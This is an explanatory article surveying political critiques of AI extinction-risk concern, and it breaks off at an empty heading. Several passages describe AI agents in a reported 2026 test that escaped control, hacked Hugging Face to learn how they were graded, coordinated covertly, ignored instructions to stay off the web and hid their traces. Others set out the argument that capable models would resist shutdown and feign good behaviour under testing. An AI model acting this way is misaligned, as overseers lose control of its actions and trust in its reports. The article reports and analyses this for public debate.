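# Why people across politics reject AI risk concern, and what their critiques get right

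## What is the AI risk concern, and who rejects it?

AI risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that this risk deserves action now. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve themselves (Oldenburg and Papyshev, *The Stories We Govern By*, 2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the worry to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People who hold this view now include scientists who built modern AI, many employees of the companies that sell it, and the researchers, funders and campaigners in the AI safety field, who work mainly on preventing such catastrophes.

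Socialists reject AI risk concern, as do many trade unionists and libertarians. So does much of the AI ethics field, the researchers and advocates who work mainly on documented harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. These groups agree on little else, and they reject it for different reasons.

### The argument

Most versions come down to five claims.

1. AI systems keep growing more capable. In four years they went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, as Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), points out. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. If the trend continues it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
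2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. Nobody writes a goal into a modern model line by line. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well, and more than one internal tendency can earn the same score. A model that learned to be helpful and a model that learned to please its graders look alike until the graders can no longer check the work.
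3. A capable system with the wrong goals has reasons to resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal intact and controls more resources. A good enough planner would therefore avoid shutdown and retraining, and would behave well under testing for as long as testing mattered. Hatred of humans plays no part in this.
4. A superintelligent system that resisted would probably win. It could copy itself to other computers, pay or deceive people to act for it, and attack infrastructure or design pathogens.
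5. Companies race. Each lab can believe all of the above and carry on, because stopping would hand the lead to a rival that worries less.

How much follows depends on how confident one is in each claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are close to certain. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would almost surely pursue something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, points out that the book also relies on a premise it barely defends, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals of its own.

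Most people who hold the concern think only that the claims, taken together, are likely enough to act on. The combined probability depends heavily on the estimate for each claim. Someone who gives each of the first four claims a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about a 13 percent chance that all four are true. At 30 percent each, the chance is below 1 percent. People in the field call their final figure p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

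### Who holds it

The landmark public statement of AI risk concern is a single sentence from May 2023, in which hundreds of researchers and public figures asked the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, led the list of signatories, followed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the heads of other leading labs, as Garrison Lovely reported in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) for the American socialist magazine Jacobin. The statement gives no probability, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

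Several prominent people have separately estimated the risk. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's figure is 25 percent, but for things going "really, really badly", which is a wider category. Estimates also come from outside the industry. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission and a critic of big technology firms, put hers at 15 percent, according to *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025). These estimates also combine different routes to disaster. As Axios notes, "doom" covers both people using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control, so a critic who refutes one of these risks has not refuted the other.

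### September 2026

For three years the warnings drew modest public attention. Then, in late July, OpenAI reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Outside investigators later found that some 1,200 agents had coordinated on message boards they had built without permission, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) in the left-wing magazine The Nation. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own agents. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI labs signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until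 a regulator had set safety rules.

Five days later Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

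Coxon's case was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the labs' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, but not fake. He said that researchers see the hazard and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster, and argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

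A reply from inside the company made the resignation newsworthy. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that same evening, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at over 10 percent within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning to make its goals match the intended ones. Samuel Marks, another safety lead there, added that concern tends to rise with seniority.

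Retellings of Hubinger's statement tended to omit two of its limits. He called the risk from existing models "low", and he did not explain how extinction would happen, as the Bahraini news site GDN Online reported. The 10 percent figure was also his own judgement, not a company forecast or the output of a model. Other serious researchers put it far lower, some at effectively zero.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference partly to existing public anger about data centres and partly to an availability cascade. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use that term for a process in which people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily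 as false ones, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon is right. Politicians also reacted, with Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, calling the risk "scary as hell" and President Trump calling the whole thing a hoax.

### Four kinds of objection

The rebuttals began within days and ran into October. They read as one chorus of dismissal, but they contain four separate objections.

One objection is that the catastrophe is not coming. The writer Richard Seymour makes a philosophical case for this in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may describe its regular behaviour as goal-seeking because this helps predict it, but in his view the risk argument then treats the description as a real cause that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation. This fairly criticises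 loose talk about what machines want. It weakens the risk argument less than Seymour supposes, because the claim about resisting correction requires only a system that steers towards some outcome and finds another way when something blocks it. A chess program, for example, defends its king without having an inner life. Whether a model keeps one stable aim from task to task is a harder, factual question.

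Marc Hyden makes a cruder argument in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), an op-ed that the free-market think tank republished from The Newnan Times-Herald. He argues that past prophets of doom were wrong, including those who relied on the Mayan calendar, so people who predict an AI catastrophe probably are too. That record is a good reason to distrust prophets in general. But people who are still alive can only have seen predictions of human extinction fail, whatever the true odds, and none of those failures bears on how AI training works.

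A second objection is that the people sounding the alarm are selling something. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, an essay for the news site Zeteo, the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) warns against treating the industry as the most trustworthy source on its own future. Seymour calls this phenomenon criti-hype, Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts and spreads the exaggerated claims of the thing it criticises. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, in the British magazine Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists barely asked where the claims came from and assumed that whoever builds the technology must know best.

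The charge is weak against Coxon personally. He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gave up a stake that a higher valuation would have made more valuable. Seymour grants that both Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. The charge is stronger against the companies, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Robby Soave, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason on 11 September, dismissed the theory that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", which Musk and others were promoting despite Musk's own 20 percent estimate. Soave still thought the alarm could be marketing, and asked how anyone had arrived at 10 percent, which Hubinger did not explain in his post. Even proof of a sales motive, though, would only be a reason to give the seller's testimony less weight, and would not show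 that the warning is false.

The priority objection is that other harms matter more. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that nobody has to wait for a future catastrophe to see the havoc AI is causing in war, health care and other fields. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. Someone can hold the priority objection and still think extinction is possible. The objection rests on the empirical assumption that attention to one harm takes attention away from others.

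Libertarians mostly make the remaining objection, that the remedy would do more harm than the risk itself. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, headlined a 29 September post by Rikki Schlott "The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It". Two weeks earlier, Cato's Huddleston (2026) had argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there are better solutions than shutting down innovation. Hyden expects the Sanders bill to lead to lost medicines, a weaker economy and military, and a China that "would then easily surpass us". He would let companies regulate themselves. But the people running those companies describe a race that none of them can leave on their own, and Amodei responded to the September alarm by calling for a slower pace and for cooperation between governments. The China objection is stronger against a purely American ban than against the bill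 as announced, which would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

Critics often raise several of these objections at once. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026) denies the danger in its headline and attacks the remedy in its subtitle. But accepting one objection doesn't require accepting the others. A company can profit from a warning that is true. Someone can believe the danger is real but think a ban is unworkable, or dismiss the danger and still want the labs under strict public control. Some objections are even hard to combine, since anyone who argues that AI is too weak to threaten people will find it harder to argue that a pause would give up enormous benefits.

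| Community | Leans most on | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist left | Motive, priority | Companies profit from the warnings while doing damage now |
| Unions | Priority | Jobs and control over work come first |
| AI ethics field | Priority, danger | Documented harms outrank speculative ones |
| Libertarians | Remedy, danger | Bans and heavy rules would cost more than they save |

The rows describe tendencies, and each has dissenters. Jacobin ran pieces by Seymour and Marcetic in September, but in the same month it published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book *Obsolete* that treats AI as a major threat and the industry's concentrated power as the obstacle to managing it. In The Nation, Futrelle advised being afraid and regulating aggressively. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in the left-wing magazine Current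 Affairs, sidesteps the dispute over the odds and objects to private firms holding such power at all, whether or not extinction follows. Zeteo commissioned Soares to argue the opposite of Marx's position.

Unions' positions don't follow party lines either. Lovely's book reports that the Service Employees International Union was on the same side as Musk, against Nancy Pelosi and the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen. In February, Frazier (2026) at Cato argued in *The AI Future* for step-by-step governance that avoids both "doom" and "delirium". Oldenburg and Papyshev find that some AI ethics scholars did work that informed the European Union's AI Act, while others in the field regard reform as close to futile.

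The sharpest disagreement is between people who share most of their other politics. Some months before Coxon's resignation, Sanders hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, two of the best-known critics of AI hype, devoted an episode of their podcast to mocking it. The notes for the episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (4 May 2026), describe the panel as the latest stop on the senator's "descent into doomerism".

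## Is AI too limited to be dangerous?

Bender and Hanna mock panels on extinction because they think the technology cannot do what its makers advertise. Other critics reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Seymour argues that language models have no goals. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is powerful but expect it to spread slowly and stay under human control. These views need to be tested separately, because evidence against one may not weaken the others.

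### The parrot and the octopus

A language model calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text, adds it, and repeats the calculation. Sceptics call such a model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance. The term comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper argues that a model strings words together according to how often they occur with one another, without reference to what they mean. On this account, readers supply the meaning, because people can hardly help seeing an intention behind fluent text. Much of the paper concerns other problems, such as energy use and prejudice in training data too large for anyone to inspect.

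The philosophical argument behind the slogan came a year earlier, in Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic form (the marks or sounds) and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller expect it to give no useful answer. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot "in principle" learn meaning.

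Dan Kagan-Kans points out in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that no improvement in the models could disprove the claim that they cannot "in principle" mean anything by what they write. If meaning requires a body or an intention to communicate, a model could write a correct cure for a disease and still mean nothing by it. Philosophers have good reasons to argue about this question, which no benchmark will settle.

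But Bender and Koller also made a prediction about performance that proved wrong. When they gave the bear message to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it didn't produce useful advice. It also couldn't reliably complete "three plus five equals". Its successors could do both within a few years.

Bender and Alex Hanna took the argument to a general audience in *The AI Con* (2025), where they call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Bender also suggests replacing "AI" with "mathy maths", or with SALAMI, a joke acronym for learning algorithms, and then asking whether the SALAMI understands, a question meant to sound ridiculous. Sinha (2026) also criticizes the vocabulary in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, prompted by President Trump's proposal at the United Nations to rename frontier AI "super intelligence". Sinha thinks that both the panic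 over rogue minds and the utopian hype come from broken metaphors. Ball also thinks the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities.

Critics who call AI "mathy maths" or "SALAMI" have a point about loose language, but renaming a thing only affects questions about what it is, not what it can do. Kagan-Kans notes that "can mathy maths help us make better decisions?" remains a sensible question, and the answer is almost certainly yes. Calling AI a SALAMI also doesn't change the fact that an AI system broke into another company's computers in July.

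### How the idea spread

Kagan-Kans's Transformer essay, from early 2026, traces how the comparison of AI to a parrot spread beyond universities. The 2021 paper has about 8,000 citations, but as the idea spread, people stopped naming its authors and dropped most of their caveats. A writer in The Nation compared what AI "knows" to what a calculator knows about 2 plus 3. The New Republic said chatbots simply predicted the next word and could not think. The New York Review of Books described them as plagiarists that rearrange fragments, and n+1 credited them with great power to process patterns but no judgement. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow called AI "just a word guessing program". A social media post saying that ChatGPT knows nothing and only autocompletes sentences received more than 70,000 likes.

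Bender accepts that some machine learning is useful, such as spell-checkers. Kagan-Kans complains that others later mistook a philosophical definition for a measurement of what AI can do. He compares this to climate sceptics' old argument that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but it doesn't measure how much heat the gas traps.

He also offers an explanation for the spread. Researchers who expected fast progress moved to companies, which have the computing power, so those who stayed in universities were on average more sceptical. Academic journals are also slow, and a paper on a model's weaknesses may appear one or two model generations later. People who trust professors and distrust companies therefore hear mostly from sceptics. The explanation is plausible but rests on a few interviews.

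The essay annoyed many people on the left. Kagan-Kans had written that next-word prediction stops being simple when a system does it trillions of times. Gita Jackson gave the bluntest reply in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, writing that it is "still exactly as simple as it sounds", since doing sums billions of times doesn't make the underlying process more substantial. Jackson also complained, fairly, that Kagan-Kans gave no evidence for his claim that prediction forces a model to build representations of the world.

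The mistake in the first point is to assume that a simple task must be done in a simple way. Suppose the task is to predict what follows "347 × 86 =" in a text. A system might answer one such problem from memory, but to correctly answer problems that appear nowhere in its training data, it has to multiply or do something equivalent.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the kind used in language models only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They found a pattern of activity inside the network that tracked which pieces stood on which squares. When they edited the pattern, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. The network had built a model of a small world because it helped with prediction, though this isn't understanding in Bender's sense. Developers now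 also train systems on more than prediction, rewarding them for answers that people prefer and for working through problems step by step.

Others replied that the essay had misdescribed the left. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written sympathetically about the Luddites, rebutted it in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He described Transformer as a newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and supplies much of the AI safety field's money and staff. But Merchant does not himself hold the view that AI is only a parrot. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, he declined to call AI useless and said there was little dispute that it can write code. A historian commenting under Kagan-Kans's essay made a similar correction, saying that in the historian's experience, humanities scholars care less about whether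 chatbots work than about students who use them before learning to do the work themselves. Bracy's *The Critics are Right* mostly sides with Kagan-Kans but finds some of the rebuttals thoughtful.

The essay describes a real habit in several magazines but wrongly attributes it to the left as a whole. Many left-wing critics object to what AI does, so they accept that it has some effect.

### The stall that didn't come

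In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that the technology's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Within weeks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that Kagan-Kans thinks made AI capable of changing daily life.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who are not given to hype, admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They wrote this in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

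Success in mathematics is hard to explain on the parrot view, because fluent writing alone doesn't solve problems. In July 2025, before n+1's forecast appeared, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The problems are new every year, so memory alone would not have been enough to solve them.

Software is a similar test because a program has to run. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies.

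The crash that n+1 also forecast is a separate matter. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (June 2026), Doctorow was still discussing how to pop the bubble, and he could be right that investors are overpaying. They have overpaid for working technologies before, including railways. A crash would probably slow AI development, but it would not make existing models weaker.

Gary Marcus makes a more careful case for limits. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that networks that learn statistical patterns are good at rough approximations but bad at reliable reasoning, and that progress would need explicit symbolic methods like those in ordinary computer programs and formal logic. Progress has not visibly stalled so far. Marcus can fairly answer that many current systems pair a network with symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and proof checkers, which is close to what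 he recommended. Even if he deserves credit for that, the risks people have to worry about are those of the combined system.

He also never concluded that limited AI is safe. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training larger models, and he worries about unreliable systems that people trust too much. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) likewise argues that harm often comes from people overrating the technology.

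### Models want nothing

In Jacobin, Seymour describes a language model as a fixed function that runs whenever someone uses it. It has no subjectivity and is inactive between uses. He argues that any goals it has are human purposes that its design passively reflects, and this argument doesn't depend on how well models perform. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" for the researchers' habit of describing a model as if it had goals of its own.

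This is partly right. A trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing between uses. But the AI in the summer's incidents was an agent, which is a model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and carries out the actions it proposes, such as running a command or opening a web page. It then feeds back the result and calls the model again, sometimes for days. Notes and files carry the plan from one call to the next, so the process continues even though the model itself doesn't change.

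Seymour's contrast between a convenient description and a real cause is also less sharp than it looks. A thermostat's setting is a real cause, because turning it up makes the boiler run longer. A thermostat is harmless because it can do only one thing, so it can't respond if the boiler breaks. An agent can try something else when its first approach is blocked. It doesn't need feelings to be dangerous, just as a heat-seeking missile can follow a turning aircraft and kill the pilot without any subjective experience.

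The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not come with a will to dominate. He returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Bostrom would accept the point about domination, since his argument depends only on the claim that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to resist correction.

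The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) writes in *Roundup #87* that OpenAI told long-running agents to pursue a single goal and never give up, and that they went to great lengths to cheat, which included starting new agents and leaving messages for one another. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, a reply to the left's sceptics in Jacobin, Phillips (2026) adds that the agents had explicit instructions to stay off the web and tried to cover their tracks.

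These agents came up with the goal of breaking into another company themselves, as a step towards the goal they had been assigned. Seymour treats this move, from an assigned goal to a new and unwanted one, as a confusion in the theory.

He can still point out that the main goal came from people, who had also demanded relentless effort. The incident shows that agents find harmful ways to pursue a goal. It is much weaker evidence that they have harmful goals of their own or would carry such goals from one task to the next. A scenario in which an AI hides its hostility for months requires both.

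Even an AI agent with an ordinary assignment has a reason to remove whatever slows it down, which can include supervision. OpenAI's agents took a small step toward this when they tried to hide what they had done.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's view, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute as *AI as Normal Technology*, requires much less skepticism about AI. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they predict that its transformative effects will take decades. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They consider this the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it.

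The argument is that AI affects the world through a series of stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies build products with it. People and organisations decide to use the products, then slowly rearrange their work around them. A lab may double a model's skill at reading scans in a year, but a hospital still has to buy the product, train its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes.

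A few months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarized the core of their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene and needn't worry so much about how fast capabilities grow. They also told readers won over by GPT-5's disappointing launch that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. As an example, they cited Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster from the AI safety field whose 2021 predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate" but whose predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong.

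Later events undermined the sentence about deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when only testers were using them. In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan published a list of their mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, trusted companies to take basic precautions, and underrated "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than at others of similar difficulty. Underrating jaggedness led them to misjudge AI's progress in hacking.

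They kept the rest of the framework. They read the incidents mainly as security failures that known methods would have prevented, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself and prefer defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also think events support their continuity hypothesis, because the agents were caught misbehaving while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. On policy, they now agree with the AI safety field that action is urgent.

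The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* objects to the whole approach. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but not that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

A more specific problem is that the speed limits apply weakly inside a frontier lab, which can use its own tools the day they work. An accident could start there before hospitals adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answered this in their 2025 guide, where they wrote that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. That is convincing for hospital budgets and licensing rules, but less so for computer networks, where the limit is other people's software and a better hacker can get past it.

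### From capability to catastrophe

The critics are right that AI is unreliable in ways its best results don't show. Jackson's example is a chatbot that counts two Rs in "strawberry" instead of three. Developers can fix a particular mistake like that one, but it comes from an unevenness in AI's abilities, so a model that is good at mathematics or hacking may still fail at something a child can do. Narayanan warns in *AI as Normal Technology* (the slides, not the essay) that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it will be useful.

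Unreliability matters for the extinction argument because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 200-step plan without a mistake only about 13 percent of the time. This gives some protection against long plans that one mistake could ruin. It gives less protection against agents that notice their errors and retry, and hardly any against attacks that need to succeed only once in a thousand attempts.

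It is also reasonable to expect slow adoption. Kagan-Kans notes that the public took up ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer technology, but opening an account is quicker than changing how an organisation works. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that this later stage will take decades, and it is too early to test their forecast. If they are right, AI will for some time control fewer of the systems through which it could do damage.

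Phillips quotes Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, who asked in September how AI would kill literally everyone: "What's the mechanism?" An AI system would have to do far more than break into a website. It would have to stay hidden or hold out against a response, keep control of enough computers, and do something in the physical world that no government could contain. Phillips answers that people don't have to find extinction especially plausible to expect dangers much greater than the sceptics admit. That is sensible policy advice, but it doesn't answer Robinson's question.

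The clumsiness of OpenAI's agents suggests that the gap is still wide, but it may narrow. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort from that clumsiness, but they also write that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in methods of control.

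## Is talk of extinction a way of selling AI?

Anyone who thinks the danger is remote has to explain why so many people who build AI keep warning about it. The most popular explanation is that the warnings are advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

This explanation combines three claims: the speakers don't believe their own warnings, AI companies profit from the warnings, and the idea of extinction risk is prominent because those companies promote it. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

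### From criti-hype to doom marketing

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype." His 2021 essay on it was mostly about critics. He complained that academics and journalists took companies' boasts at face value and simply presented them as dangers. If a firm claimed its algorithms could steer people's desires, they called this terrifying without checking whether the algorithms worked.

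Writers later directed the accusation at the sellers instead of the critics. When Vice had Vinsel on a podcast to discuss AI, the introduction listed technologies that could "ruin us all" and added that people tell you this "when they're selling something". In Jacobin in September 2026, Seymour applied the word to Coxon and Hubinger, who work or worked on the product. The same week, Marx made a similar charge that stories of escaping agents generate press and impress investors.

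In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, describes how such a pitch would work. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history to justify the capital they absorb. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails." He thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

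Brian Merchant calls the practice "doom marketing", and the computer scientist Cal Newport calls it "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report warning that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. A fire risk makes a truck worse, but an AI model that can outwit a security team is probably also good at ordinary programming, so a warning about the danger also implies that the model is good.

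### The "psyop"

On the right, the same suspicion usually includes a claim of conspiracy. By late 2024, Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance had taken up versions of an argument that left-wing critics had made popular, according to Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* in Obsolete. After Coxon resigned, Elon Musk accused him of taking part in a vast "psy op" (psychological operation) and said the announcement seemed "like a setup". *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (Pinsker, 2026), a column on the conservative site PJ Media, mentioned AI doomerism and Governor Gavin Newsom in the same headline.

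Musk abandoned the theory within days. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, reports that Musk more or less agreed with a one-in-ten chance of extinction, endorsed the call to pace AI development and told a podcast that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". His company SpaceX both sells computing capacity to Anthropic and competes with it, so a critic could find a financial motive for either opinion. Cruz also ended up calling the risk "scary as hell".

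Soave reports in Reason that people who believed the alarm was a psyop pointed to how well coordinated it seemed. He thinks they overlooked more ordinary reasons why politicians and reporters repeated it. For it to be a psyop, somebody must have arranged it in advance, which messages, payments or shared drafts could show. Colleagues replying within hours and a company having statements ready would fit a plan, but they would fit equally well with an office where people had been having the same argument for years.

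### Do the speakers believe it?

If the warnings were just a way to sell AI, we would expect them to have begun when there was something to sell. We would also expect people in the industry to drop them in private, those who leave to admit they exaggerated, and few people without a stake in AI to share the fear.

The timing doesn't fit the claim that talk of extinction is a way of selling AI, because Sam Altman and Elon Musk were voicing their fears before OpenAI existed. In February 2015, nearly a year before the company began, Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk was already so insistent about the danger in 2014 that Mark Zuckerberg invited him over to persuade him to tone it down, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Obsolete cites. This evidence isn't perfectly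 clean, because by June 2015 Altman was helping to found OpenAI. He also joked in public that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Seymour notes that fear of the technology was part of the case for starting OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, so the belief soon became useful to the company.

There is less evidence about private conversations. Only one anonymous employee at a leading lab told Lovely that they had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and found that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". Several sources also say that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, privately accepts that AI could kill everyone and dismisses efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". If they are right, he has been hiding his belief in the danger, which is the opposite of the feigned concern that critics describe.

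Some insiders have given up money, or expected to, so that they could speak freely. Coxon gave up shares. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to lose him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their equity. The political scientist David Karpf is unimpressed by Coxon's sacrifice and predicts that Coxon will soon have another well-paid job in AI safety. But Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, also rejects the idea that the insiders are pretending: "These guys do believe what they are saying." If hundreds of employees knew it was a pretence, it would also be hard to keep secret, because many of them leave for competitors who would gladly expose it.

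Some people with no AI to sell also share the fear. Yoshua Bengio stayed in academia when many of his peers joined technology companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. Lina Khan, a former regulator, criticizes the industry.

Still, the labs keep building the technology they warn about. Newport thinks that if they believe their products might destroy humanity, they must stop immediately and spend everything they have on stopping other labs. If they don't believe it, he thinks, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

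Anthropic gives a third answer, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-minded developers should be at the front. It calls this position "a calculated bet" in the document that describes the character it wants its Claude models to have (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Suppose the head of a lab thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless rival leads and 15 percent if his own lab does. He could be terrified of AI and still build it, because he thinks that doing so lowers the risk by five percentage points.

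But every lab head can do the same calculation and reach the same answer. If the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 15 percent, they would all have made things worse while each thought he was helping. Their reasoning also justifies what an ambitious person would have wanted to do anyway. Seymour says of the builders that "the risk is the justification", and Karpf thinks each of these men has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his company getting there first. Both describe self-serving belief, which is different from lying and probably more dangerous in somebody who runs a lab.

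What AI companies give up is better evidence of whether they believe their warnings than what their executives say, and that evidence is mixed. Altman ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026, telling an interviewer that this would be an "ill-advised moment" given everything happening in safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A company gives something up by delaying, but it also avoids selling shares to a nervous public. The week after Coxon resigned, several sources said that Anthropic would probably still list that year (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*). Legum also saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing its own model development, although Amodei had just published an essay asking the whole industry to do so.

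So the claim that people who warn of extinction don't believe their own warnings doesn't hold for most of them. It is hardest to rule out for a few chief executives, whose tone has changed more than once.

### Do the companies profit from it?

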